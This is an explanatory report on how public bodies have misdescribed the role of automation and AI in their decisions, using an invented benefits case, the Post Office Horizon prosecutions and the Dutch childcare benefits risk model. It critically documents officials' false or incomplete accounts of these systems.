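# How public bodies have misdescribed the part played by automation and AI in their decisions

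## What it means to say a computer took part in a decision

Public bodies use computer systems to help decide who receives a benefit, who owes the state money, what grade a student gets and sometimes whom to prosecute. When someone contests a decision, or a court or parliament looks into it, officials have to explain what the computer did. Several times since 1999 their explanation has been false. In Britain the Post Office prosecuted branch managers based on records from its Horizon accounting system. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents on childcare benefits as fraudsters. The Australian government raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients under a scheme nicknamed Robodebt, and England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set grades after ministers cancelled the 2020 exams. Disputes in 2025 and 2026 concern an algorithm that assesses older Australians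 for care, and official documents that staff produced with generative AI (systems that write text or make images on request and can state falsehoods fluently).

Automation means any step in a decision that a computer system carries out without a person judging the individual case. AI is a narrower term for systems that learn patterns from data, and much automation doesn't use it.

### Five roles in one decision

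In an invented case, Anna works irregular shifts in a warehouse and receives housing benefit from her council. Tom, a benefits officer, writes to her, stating that he has reviewed her claim, that she earned more last year than she declared, and that she must repay £1,200.

A computer could have played a part in this decision at five points. The most basic is record-keeping. Tom relied on a database of the wages Anna's employer reports each month and the benefit the council pays her. Nobody judges Anna at this stage, but if the database duplicates an entry, every later step will rely on that error.

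A computer may also have chosen Anna's file. Suppose a model compares each current claim with past ones and gives it a risk score, which officials use to choose whom to check. Anna's score was high, so Tom opened her file but not her neighbour's.

Software then applies the formula in the benefit regulations to calculate what Anna should have received. This is a rule-based system, which applies fixed instructions that people wrote and does not learn from data.

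Two months of Anna's wages are missing, however, so a statistical model estimates them from what people in similar jobs usually earn. Tom's screen shows the estimate in the same column as her real wages, to the penny. Anna may have earned less than the estimate, for example if she was ill for both months.

Last, a generative AI tool condenses her sixty-page file into half a page for Tom and drafts the letter that he sends.

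Official lists divide these roles a little differently. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia's federal watchdog on public administration, gives these examples in *Automated Decision-making* (2025): a system can make a decision, recommend one, provide commentary on the law, write summaries or preliminary assessments, or establish facts by matching data from other sources. The list has no separate item for selecting cases to check. An agency can easily regard selection as routine administration because opening a file changes nobody's entitlement, but only people whose files officials open can receive a demand for £1,200.

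The question of how much of Anna's decision was automated has several defensible answers, depending on whether it is about the approval, the work or the evidence. Tom's manager could answer "none of it", because Tom approved the demand. The programmer might answer "nearly all of it", because software produced the facts, the figure and the wording. Someone interested only in the missing wages would say that the council guessed two months and calculated ten.

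Scholars also disagree about who counts as the human in the loop. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) count a human as "in the loop" when a machine does the first sorting of cases and a person has some meaningful influence over what happens to a particular case, even if only to move it up a queue. They exclude the people who design and code the system. Other writers include them, and by that wider definition every system has a human in the loop. An official who wants to reassure the public therefore has a choice of definitions. The New South Wales Ombudsman found in *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024) that agencies sometimes wrongly assume that a system does not count as automated decision-making if a person is involved at some point.

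### Signing and deciding

Suppose Tom spent forty seconds on Anna's claim, saw only the half-page summary and could not change the figure. It would be hard to say that he made the decision, even though he signed it.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. "Solely" means without meaningful human involvement, so the article still applies if a person gives only a token signature. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written by an EU advisory body on data protection, treats the article as a general ban, with exceptions for decisions that are needed for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

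In February 2026 Britain replaced Article 22 with a more permissive scheme, which Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes as led by safeguards. The new scheme keeps the test of meaningful involvement, which the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explains in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should have the authority and discretion to change the result, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind the decision. Every decision has to be reviewed before it takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement.

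If Tom had instead opened the wage records, noticed the two missing months, telephoned the warehouse and halved the demand, he would have made the decision, even though the computer would still have played all five roles. Anna's letter might have been identical apart from the sum, so she could not tell from it which had happened. She would need evidence of what Tom looked at and what he was able to change, which is a good reason for the ICO's advice that organisations keep a record of how the human took part.

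It is unclear whether software that calculates a benefit by formula, without profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person), makes an automated decision in the legal sense. The Article 29 Working Party gives a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence as an example of automated decision-making. The ICO, however, suggests that a system is not making its own decision when it merely applies a simple rule set by a human, as when a shop accepts some payment cards and rejects others. The ICO's example of an automated benefit decision does involve profiling. A council might therefore sincerely report that it takes no solely automated decisions even though software sets every amount it pays.

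### Four forms of misdescription

A misdescription is an account of a system's part in a decision that is materially false or incomplete. An error or omission is material if it could affect what the audience does next, such as whether the person affected by the decision appeals, or how much a judge trusts a printout.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues supply the best starting point, a grid that sets whether a human really influences the outcome against whether one appears to.

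| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to have influence** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| **No human appears to have influence** | Faux automation | Full automation |

"Skeuomorphic" is a designer's word for a feature that remains only as ornament, like the shutter click of a phone camera. A person can also be an ornament, as in the paper's example of a clerk at a vehicle licensing office who delivers bad news but cannot make exceptions to the rule. The paper's cases of faux automation include Expensify, an expenses app whose customers believed that software was reading their receipts when hired workers were transcribing some of them. Both can occur in the same system. Google's telephone assistant Duplex at first did not tell the people it called that they were speaking to a machine, and the company later admitted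 that about a quarter of its calls began with a human caller.

Understating automation is the counterpart in government of skeuomorphic humanity. Tom does this when he claims to have "reviewed" Anna's file after forty seconds. Anna will expect that a good argument might change his mind, and will waste her appeal on him, though he cannot change the figure.

A public body can also make the opposite error and overstate automation. Suppose the council's finance director had ordered staff to pursue shift workers that spring, but the council told Anna "the system flagged you". She would then complain about the system rather than the director's order. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that when people make the judgments, we nearly always care which people they are, and that the appearance of automation keeps us from asking.

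Their grid covers who decides a case, but it does not fully cover the evidence on which the case rests. A public body can also hide human intervention in a supposedly automatic record. Suppose a supplier's technicians can and do edit a wage database, but the council assures a tribunal judge that the database is filled automatically from employers' returns and that nobody can edit it. When Anna tells the tribunal that her entry for March is wrong, the judge has no reason to ask who altered it, and she looks like a liar.

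An official can be candid about how much a machine did and still mislead people by naming the wrong kind of system. If the council calls its estimate of Anna's missing wages a "calculation", she will check the arithmetic and find no errors, when the weak point is the assumption that she earned what similar workers earn. If the council calls the benefit formula "AI", critics will look for biased training data that does not exist, and nobody will ask who wrote the formula or whether the law allowed it.

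### Lying, leaving out and not knowing

An official lies by saying something about the system that they know is false. In cases of omission, the official knows a fact that the audience needs but leaves it out, though everything they do say may be true. In cases of ignorance, the official believes the false account. Anna loses £1,200 in all three cases, but the blame and the remedy differ. A duty to disclose can make someone reveal a fact they are withholding, but it does much less when nobody who answers questions knows the fact.

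Ignorance of this kind is common enough to take seriously. When the NSW Ombudsman asked public bodies to report their automated systems, few departments had a single unit that knew about all of its department's systems. The responses still listed 275 systems in use or planned, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector*. That count may be incomplete, because participation was voluntary and the researchers had few ways to check the answers. It would miss any system that an agency had itself lost track of. Officials could also have had a reason to omit systems without acting in bad faith, as some feared that publishing even a system's name could create a security risk.

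An outsider can't tell why an agency says nothing about automated decisions. In October 2025, staff at Australia's federal information regulator searched the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, as described in the OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies*. They could not identify automated decision-making from public sources for 74% of the agencies, according to GovTech Review's *APS disclosure of automated decision-making could be improved*. Some of these agencies may have had nothing to disclose, since an agency with authority to automate decisions doesn't necessarily use it. Others could have concealed their use of automation, neglected to disclose it, or failed to tell their web teams about it.

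The categories also mix inside a large organisation. A technician may know that staff can edit the records, a manager may leave this out of a briefing, and a press officer or minister may then repeat the briefing in good faith. The final statement is false, but the person who makes it is not lying. Investigators therefore have to establish what each person knew, and "the department knew" is usually too crude. Ignorance is not always an excuse, because someone who assures a court that a system is reliable has a duty to find out first.

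### Why systems that were not AI still matter

Most of the systems in the older cases were not AI. Horizon was accounting software, Robodebt ran on a fixed formula, and the English exam model followed a statistical procedure that officials had specified. The exception is the Dutch risk model, which learned from past claims. Anton van den Hengel, who directs an Australian AI research centre, said in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023) that Robodebt involved no AI, "just ordinary human decision-making applied at scale". His centre promotes AI, so he had an interest in the distinction, but he was right about the technology. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, which called the system "extremely rigid" because the coded rules stayed in place until people changed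 them.

Law and scholarship distinguish less clearly between automation and AI. In the European Commission's *Recital 12*, part of the AI Act's preamble, EU legislators defined AI by its capacity to infer and meant to exclude systems that only execute rules defined by people. Yet they also included some systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded. Lawyers writing in Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) complain that the Commission's guidelines made this contradiction worse. *The Automated Welfare State*, an academic chapter, treats automated decision-making as a subset of AI, but an Australian Senate committee points out in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* that automated decision-making existed before AI and need not use it. The committee's usage fits the history better. Because the terms are used so loosely, though,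 a public body's use of the wrong one is weak evidence that it meant to deceive.

The old cases bear on AI because officials gave false accounts even of systems that a competent programmer could have read line by line. Systems that learn from data tend to behave less predictably than those people program by hand, as AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) notes, so even an honest official will find them harder to describe. They are also harder to check afterwards. An auditor who has the rules and the inputs can run Anna's benefit formula again years later and get the same figure. But a generative system can produce different content from the same input, as the computer scientist Jie Lu told the Parliament of Australia's inquiry, so if nobody kept the half-page summary that Tom read, running the tool again may not reproduce it.

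We can compare cases as different as a prosecution and an exam grade by asking what the system did, what officials said about it and to whom, who knew otherwise, and how the truth came out. In Anna's case, the system picked her file, estimated two months of her wages, worked out the debt and drafted the letter. Tom told her that he had reviewed the claim, and the council told a tribunal that nobody could edit the wage records. Tom knew that he had not meaningfully reviewed the claim. The supplier's technicians knew that the council's statement was false, but no one had asked them. The truth came out because Anna had kept her payslips.

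## Post Office Horizon: computer records presented as proof, 1999 to 2026

Hundreds of sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most British post offices under contract, had much the same experience as Anna had with her wage records. The Post Office presented Horizon's figures as a reliable record of what they had taken in and paid out. But Horizon had software faults that showed losses that had not occurred, and staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could change a branch's records remotely.

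Between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, the Post Office prosecuted people who worked in its branches in England and Wales, using Horizon data to prove that money was missing. Public prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people and that many thousands more had been held responsible for losses that did not exist.

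### From a book of stamps to a debt

In 1996 ICL Pathway, a company that became part of Fujitsu, won a contract to pay welfare benefits by card instead of paper book. The card project collapsed in 1999, and the Post Office and Pathway reused the work to computerise the branches with a system called Horizon, which they introduced between autumn 1999 and early 2002. The first version, Legacy Horizon, ran until 2010, when Horizon Online replaced it. A third version, HNG-A, followed in 2017.

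Horizon was a very large rule-based system that handled about 6 million transactions a day. Sir Peter Fraser, the High Court judge who tried the sub-postmasters' case against the Post Office, described its calculations as "essentially arithmetical" in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019). When a clerk sold a book of stamps for £8.40, Horizon added £8.40 to the branch's cash and took one book off its stock. This method, double-entry bookkeeping, records every transaction as two entries that cancel out, so a mistake in one of them shows up as an imbalance. It can't by itself catch a whole transaction that the software records twice, because the duplicate balances too.

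The counter terminals sent their data to central computers, which passed it to the Post Office's accounts and to clients such as banks. At the end of each trading period, usually four weeks, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock in the branch and typed in the totals. Horizon compared them with its own figures and produced a branch trading statement. If the sub-postmaster's totals were lower than Horizon's, the difference was a shortfall, which the contract required the sub-postmaster to "make good".

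### A £24,000 shortfall at Dalmellington

In October 2015 the sub-postmaster at Dalmellington, in Scotland, tried to transfer £8,000 in cash to their outreach branch (a part-time service run from a van or village hall), but Horizon recorded a transfer of £32,000.

Fujitsu traced the error to two short programs, one that logged a user on and one that forced a log-out. The log-out program did not close the log-on program properly and left it on a list of unfinished tasks. When the sub-postmaster logged back in and recorded the delivery, the "pouch delivery" screen stayed open with the Enter key still working. Each further press repeated the last step, and the sub-postmaster pressed it three more times.

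Suppose that the outreach till already held £2,000, a figure invented here to complete the sum.

| Step | Cash in the till | Cash according to Horizon | Apparent shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the delivery | £2,000 | £2,000 | £0 |
| First press of Enter | £10,000 | £10,000 | £0 |
| Second press | £10,000 | £18,000 | £8,000 |
| Third press | £10,000 | £26,000 | £16,000 |
| Fourth press | £10,000 | £34,000 | £24,000 |

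(Fraser in one place describes the duplicates as cash leaving the main branch. But the faulty screen confirmed deliveries, and the later corrections reversed duplicate receipts, so the shortfall would have appeared where the cash arrived.)

Without a correction, the sub-postmaster would have reached the end of the period with £24,000 too little in the till. For any shortfall above £150, Horizon offered a choice between putting the money in and "settling centrally", which meant asking the Post Office for time to pay, although it sounds like a way to contest the figure. If the Post Office agreed, it could deduct the debt from the sub-postmaster's pay over twelve months, or £2,000 a month in this example. A sub-postmaster who refused both options could not complete the trading statement, which the branch needed to open for the next period. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and a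 Fujitsu witness conceded at trial that the designers had left it out deliberately. Sub-postmasters could ring a helpline, but Horizon did not record that they had called.

Fraser found no evidence that anyone had ultimately lost money to this bug. Fujitsu found 112 possible incidents between 2010 and 2015, and in 108 either the Post Office had issued a correction or the sub-postmaster had reversed the duplicate. But the fault had been in the system for five years before Fujitsu or the Post Office knew it was a fault. The Post Office's barrister put it to an expert that an outsider could not tell a duplicate caused by the screen from one caused by a careless clerk. Fraser thought this helped the other side, and he was surely right, because an investigator who found apparent human error would not have ruled out the software.

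The corrections were also a weaker safeguard than they sound. People at the Post Office decided on them by comparing Horizon with clients' data, and issued more than 100,000 a year from 2006. There are no comprehensive figures on how many were wrong. The Post Office upheld 77% of the disputed corrections involving the bank Santander, so nearly a quarter of those had been mistakes.

Another bug went undiagnosed until a branch's complaint reached Fujitsu. In 2011 Horizon reused old figures that it should have deleted, so entries from the previous year reappeared in the accounts of 14 branches. One branch showed a loss of £9,799.88 and another a gain of £3,100. The two branches with the largest discrepancies reported them. The Post Office wrote off the sums but did not ask Fujitsu to investigate, and the false entries came back a year later. Fujitsu received the complaint on 25 February 2013,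 and its engineers found the cause in three days.

Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) has 29 numbered entries, the earliest from 1999 and the latest from 2017 and 2018. At least five had no effect on branch accounts, but the Post Office's own expert accepted strong evidence that 12 bugs had caused lasting discrepancies.

### Who else could write in the ledger

Experts on both sides agreed that Fujitsu needed some remote access to support the system. In December 2019, the High Court described access that went much further. Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transactions, apply fixes that affected branch data, and rebuild the data, all without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent. A transaction they inserted could look as though the sub-postmaster had entered it at the counter.

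A set of permissions called APPSUP let its holders do more or less whatever they wanted. Everyone in Fujitsu's software support centre had it for many years, although internal documents recorded that they were not supposed to. Jason Coyne, the sub-postmasters' IT expert, established that staff used it 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, about once every working day. Fujitsu's witnesses described this use as support work, and the figure does not show how many times accounts were altered. Nobody can count the alterations, because Fujitsu kept no logs of its privileged users before 2009 and logged only when they signed on and off until July 2015. Fraser was nevertheless satisfied that remote access had affected branch accounts on some occasions.

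The Post Office's own staff had narrower powers than Fujitsu's. They could insert transactions only while present in the branch, where the sub-postmaster would probably notice. A statement that "the Post Office" could not alter accounts from outside could therefore be true of its own employees and still mislead anyone who did not know what Fujitsu's staff could do.

Horizon's records could also attribute the system's own actions to a person. On 4 October 2012 a customer in Lepton, Yorkshire, paid a £76.09 telephone bill. According to the Post Office's management data, the sub-postmaster then reversed the payment, so the Post Office sent him a correction for £76.09, which he paid. But he denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, checked the audit data, a separate store of everything that had happened on the system, and found that Horizon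 had reversed the payment itself.

The audit data was the best evidence available, and the only source that recorded every keystroke. The Post Office could get it only from Fujitsu, which charged for requests. It did not consult the full data before deciding how to handle discrepancies, and argued in court that doing so for every correction would be slow and expensive. Fraser accepted that for routine corrections, but saw no sensible reason not to consult the data in a serious dispute, still less in a prosecution. Sub-postmasters had much less information. Their transaction logs stayed available for 42 days, later 60, and they could print them only on till rolls. A Post Office witness used the length of the courtroom to show how long the roll for one busy day would be.

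### "You are the only one"

When sub-postmasters rang the helpline about losses they couldn't explain, staff told many of them that the system was sound and that nobody else was having such trouble. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, has described following the helpline's instructions and watching a shortfall of about £2,000 double on the screen. She borrowed money to repay the Post Office, and in 2008 she pleaded guilty to false accounting.

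The statement that others had no trouble was false almost from the start. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, complaints began almost as soon as the system reached branches. Some Fujitsu employees knew even before the rollout that Horizon could create false gains and losses. Some helpline operators may have simply repeated what their managers told them, but the effect on callers was the same. Someone who believes that 12,000 other branches balance every month will suspect her assistants of theft or doubt her own arithmetic before she suspects the computer. She is also unlikely to look for others with the same problem.

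Because of their contract with the Post Office, many sub-postmasters signed accounts they thought were wrong so that they could open the next morning. Prosecutors could then charge them with false accounting for stating that the cash was there, even when the loss they were covering up had never happened.

### What the courts heard

In early 2004, Horizon showed repeated shortfalls at the branch Lee Castleton ran in Bridlington, Yorkshire, and he rang for help many times. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer, so he defended himself in the High Court. A Fujitsu support specialist testified that she had found no evidence of a problem with the system. In January 2007, Judge Richard Havery held that the losses were real and that Horizon had been working properly in all material respects. He ordered Castleton to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000,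 which bankrupted him.

The judge in that case relied partly on the accounts that Castleton had signed, treating them as settled between him and the Post Office, so Castleton had to prove them wrong. Fraser rejected that premise in 2019, writing that a sub-postmaster cannot be criticised for "accepting" an entry if there is no choice but to accept it. He also found it remarkable that the Post Office had contested the point, since its own system had no way to record a dispute.

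Three years later, in October 2010, the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, who had run a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, for stealing about £74,000. Her trial came closer than most to testing whether Horizon was reliable. She had her own IT expert, and the jury heard about a real Horizon bug, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk. But the prosecutor told them that Horizon was robust and that Misra would have noticed any computer problem. Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, of theft, and the judge sentenced her to fifteen months in prison.

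The jury did not hear about another bug that Fujitsu and the Post Office were discussing that autumn. It made some discrepancies vanish from a branch's own figures while leaving them in the Post Office's accounts. Staff from both organisations met to discuss how to fix this. One option was for Fujitsu to change the branch's figures itself, and staff noted the worry that this would raise questions of tampering. They also noted a possible effect on court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's integrity. The bug was in Horizon Online, which Misra had never used, so it could not have caused her losses. It was still highly relevant to the jury's decision, because it contradicted the claim that a user would notice a fault, and because the discussion of how to fix it showed that people outside the branch could write to the branch's accounts.

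The omission is easy to miss because much of what the prosecution presented was true. Horizon processed most transactions correctly, and the jury learned of one bug. But it lacked the information that would have made the printouts ordinary disputed evidence that either the defendant or a technician might have altered.

### A presumption in favour of the machine

English law made this evidence easier to use in 2000. Until then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a criminal court to admit a document produced by a computer only if the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents.

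The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended abolishing this test in 1997. It thought the test was becoming impractical as computers grew more complex, and it accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data-entry mistakes. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, while engineers were still installing Horizon in branches. Courts returned to an older common-law presumption that a mechanical instrument was working properly at the relevant time unless there was evidence otherwise.

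The Dalmellington bug fits neither of the Commission's categories. The operator entered the right amount, and Horizon recorded it four times without indicating that it had done so.

In theory, the presumption only requires a defendant to produce some evidence that the computer might have gone wrong. The prosecution must then prove that its records are reliable, as it must prove any other part of its case. But sub-postmasters could not see Fujitsu's archives of known errors and reported incidents, where they might have found such evidence. Even in the High Court, where the sub-postmasters' lawyers had the money to fight for these documents, Fujitsu produced several thousand of the error records only during the trial and well after it. A defendant like Castleton, without a lawyer or an expert, had no realistic chance of obtaining them.

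Would the old test have saved anyone? I doubt it would have done so by itself.

Courts had interpreted section 69 loosely, and in 1993 the House of Lords allowed a store detective who knew how the tills worked to vouch for their records. Long after the law stopped requiring it, Fujitsu's standard witness statements in Horizon cases still included a paragraph like the old certificate, affirming that the computer had been operating properly. A test that a supplier could satisfy with a stock paragraph gave little protection, but it at least required the side that held the records to vouch for them first.

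A group of computer scientists and lawyers, including Paul Marshall, Peter Bernard Ladkin, Bev Littlewood, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas, proposed a two-stage replacement. A party relying on a complex system would first disclose the system's known errors, security audits and change records. If these revealed a relevant weakness, or if they were missing or inadequate, that party would then have to prove that the system was reliable for the purpose in question. The group argued that large programs always contain bugs, so it makes little sense to presume that there are none. However, a full software audit would be excessive every time a prosecutor produces a text message or a speed camera reading.

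The Ministry of Justice addressed that difficulty in a call for evidence on software-generated evidence in criminal cases, which ran from January to April 2025. The ministry suggested excluding everyday material such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings from any new rule. That line is hard to draw, because a Horizon printout also looked to a jury like an everyday till record. The call for evidence did not itself change the presumption, and no replacement appears to have taken effect by December 2026.

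### What Parliament heard

MPs became involved because constituents kept bringing them the same complaints. In 2012 the Post Office agreed with a group of MPs led by James Arbuthnot to appoint the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate. By early 2015 Second Sight and the Post Office were disagreeing openly, and the House of Commons business committee called both to give evidence on 3 February.

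Four days before the session, Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive, emailed colleagues to ask whether anyone could access the system remotely. She asked for the true answer and said she hoped it was no. "I need to say no it is not possible", she wrote, leaving a gap for the reasons. Critics have read the email as Vennells telling staff which answer to bring back. Others have read it as a direct question about the right subject, from someone who was about to face MPs and did not appear to know the answer. The wording alone does not show which reading is right.

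The correct answer was available inside both organisations. Deloitte, the accountancy firm, had told the Post Office in 2014 that Fujitsu could insert transactions into branch accounts, and Fujitsu's support staff had been using their access for years. Vennells told the committee that the Post Office had so far found no evidence of miscarriages of justice. In public statements that year, the Post Office maintained that neither it nor Fujitsu could edit or remove a transaction once a branch had recorded it.

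A statement about editing transactions can also mislead if it leaves out adding them. A technician who adds a balancing entry of minus £500 has not edited or removed anything, but the branch is £500 worse off. MPs who wanted to know whether outsiders could affect a sub-postmaster's balance also needed to know whether outsiders could add transactions.

### How the truth came out

In its interim report of July 2013, Second Sight said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the Horizon software, a finding the Post Office emphasised. Second Sight also revealed that the Post Office had told it of two bugs affecting 76 branches, which undermined any suggestion that Horizon was free of errors.

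A week later Simon Clarke, a barrister at a firm that prosecuted for the Post Office, concluded in a written advice that Jenkins had known of bugs and not disclosed them in his expert statements, that this breached an expert's duty to the court, and that the Post Office should not use him as a witness again. He also warned that the Post Office had breached its own duties as a prosecutor. Jenkins later told the Inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert's duties to him. The Post Office stopped bringing prosecutions that relied on Horizon, and its lawyers reviewed past cases, but people already convicted did not learn of the advice until the appeals, more than seven years later.

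In August 2015 Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support centre in the early 2000s, told the BBC's *Panorama* that staff there could change branch data without the sub-postmaster knowing. By then Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, had spent years organising others through the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. About 555 of them sued the Post Office together.

The false account persisted for a while even in that trial. Fujitsu's witnesses at first contradicted Roll in their written statements, then corrected or partly corrected themselves. Robert Worden, the Post Office's IT expert, had written that he had "established" that Roll was wrong. He later admitted that the word was a mistake, but the High Court recounted with some exasperation that he still did not change his opinion after the corrections. Worden had assumed that Fujitsu's evidence was true and made little use of the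 sub-postmasters' evidence.

He also used statistics to defend Horizon. There had been more than three million sets of branch accounts, and he calculated that the chance of a particular kind of bug affecting a given claimant's branch in a given month was only 2 in a million. He concluded from figures like these that bugs were very unlikely to have caused the claimants' losses.

This is the chance that a bug strikes a branch picked at random. A court trying a sub-postmaster already knows that there is a shortfall and has to decide what caused it, so it needs to compare the chance of a bug with the chances of other explanations, such as theft, which is also rare. If, to invent a figure, sub-postmasters stole from 2 in every million sets of accounts, and bugs and theft were the only possible causes, a shortfall would be equally likely to come from either. The claimants were also not a random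 sample, since they had joined the action because they believed they had suffered false losses. Fraser rejected the exercise as having no evidential value. He reasoned that whether a bug hit one branch in one month does not depend on the millions of accounts in which it did not occur.

In his judgment of 16 December 2019, he found that Legacy Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the robustness of Horizon Online before 2017 was questionable. He found a material risk in both periods that the system had caused a branch's shortfall. He accepted the experts' view that HNG-A was much better, but the Inquiry has since received evidence from Fujitsu and sub-postmasters that may weaken even that view.

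The judgment did not itself overturn any convictions. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 in *Hamilton v Post Office*, including those of Hamilton and Misra, and upheld three in which it thought Horizon data had not been essential to the case. The court held that the Post Office "knew that there were serious issues about the reliability of Horizon" and that its disclosure failures had denied the defendants a fair trial. It also held that prosecuting them at all had been an affront to justice. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute, without waiting for people to appeal.

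### Who knew, and what happens next

The central point about knowledge in the Post Office's *Closing Submissions* to the Inquiry is that a court's finding that "the Post Office knew" does not show that any particular executive knew. The company was the prosecutor and therefore had the duty to disclose, so the Court of Appeal could combine what all its employees knew. The company argued that an inquiry criticising individuals must distinguish what each person actually knew from what they should have asked a colleague about. It accepted that employees could fairly be criticised for a lack of curiosity, but not for failing to learn facts they could not reasonably have been expected to find out.

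The company declined to say whose recollection the Inquiry should prefer. It pointed instead to the organisation and ways of thinking within it, including confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. For example, Jeremy Folkes, who had worked on Horizon's introduction, told the Inquiry he thought some investigators were already convinced that sub-postmasters were misbehaving, so when the system showed a branch £14,000 down "it gave them what they wanted". The company also cautioned against relying on memories shaped by later publicity. Sir Vince Cable, a former business secretary, had written that the Post Office lied to him, but he accepted in evidence that he had taken this language from following the Inquiry.

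The distinction between what the company knew and what individuals in it knew is correct, although it will suit the former managers. Attributing its failures to psychology and structure is also convenient for the company. Vennells told the Inquiry that she had been too trusting of what colleagues told her, and denied taking part in a cover-up.

Sir Wyn has so far said less about individual responsibility than many sub-postmasters hoped, because Volume 1 of his report, published in July 2025, deals mainly with the harm to victims and with compensation. He did find that a number of senior and less senior Post Office employees knew, or at the very least should have known, that Legacy Horizon, the first version, could produce false figures. Yet throughout that version's life, he wrote, the Post Office maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found that a number of employees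 at both the Post Office and Fujitsu did know that Horizon Online could produce false figures.

The rest of the report, which will cover who was responsible, is late. According to *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), an article on Post Office Scandal, a journalist's blog, the Inquiry must let people answer proposed criticism of them before it publishes, and it told participants that this would take until at least 31 August 2026 and perhaps into the autumn. Press headlines gathered by 1 December on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* did not indicate that the rest of the report had been published.

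The police are also waiting for it. Their investigation, Operation Olympos, concerns possible perjury and perverting the course of justice, and Asian Trader's *Police weigh corporate manslaughter charges in widening Post Office scandal probe* reported that it had widened to include possible corporate manslaughter. Detectives had identified 53 people of interest in a first phase focused on lawyers, investigators and security staff. The Law Gazette reported that charging decisions on lawyers were unlikely before late 2027. At the end of November 2026, according to headlines on NewsNow, the police were concentrating on 15 suspects. No court has convicted any of them over Horizon.

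## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: how parents were selected and what was said about it

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. The tax authority pays this benefit in advance, based on the income and hours of care parents expect, and settles the account after the year ends. About 583,000 households were receiving it in 2020. During the 2010s the authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Maarten Bouwmeester, 2023) gives an estimate of 26,000 people between 2012 and 2018. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

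The algorithm used in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal did discriminate, but it was only one of the ways in which parents came under suspicion, and it did not set the size of their debts. Many people know the scandal as the story of a racist algorithm, and retellings tend to merge four separate things.

| Part | What computers did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model, from 2013 | Scored every new or changed application and put the highest scores forward | Which indicators the model could use, and whether a selected parent was entitled |
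| Group investigations, 2013 to 2018 | Retrieved data about an agency's clients | Which tips to follow, whose data to request, and when to stop payments |
| FSV blacklist, until 2020 | Stored suspicions and made them available to other departments | Whom to enter, and what an entry meant |
| All-or-nothing recovery | Worked out the sum | How strictly to write and read the law |

The model did not use second nationality, but investigators working on childcare agencies did look it up. Even careful authors confuse the model with the investigators. Bouwmeester, for example, writes that the algorithm disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities with a second nationality.

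### How the model scored an application

Most applications never reached an official. Software calculated the award and posted a draft to the parent's online account, and once a month it turned the waiting drafts into formal decisions. Before each monthly run, the tax authority held back a small number of drafts for checking. The fullest account of how the authority chose these drafts is *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020 by the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

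Staff trained the risk classification model on past applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect. This produced a scorecard that gave points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare. Software then used the scorecard to give each of the month's applications a risk score between 0 and 1, and the 100 highest-scoring applications went to officials. The tax authority also described the cut-off differently, saying that officials in principle checked every application above 0.8 and the highest-scoring ones below it. A high score meant only that an application resembled past incorrect ones, so it could still be correct.

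One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. This indicator came from officials rather than from the model. The minister of finance later explained that it was based on what officials had noticed in earlier checks, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' decision to impose a fine, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), records. The model counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, even if they also held another nationality, and did not distinguish between non-Dutch nationalities such as German and Ghanaian. Not being Dutch raised the score, although the director of the benefits division said it could never produce a high score by itself.

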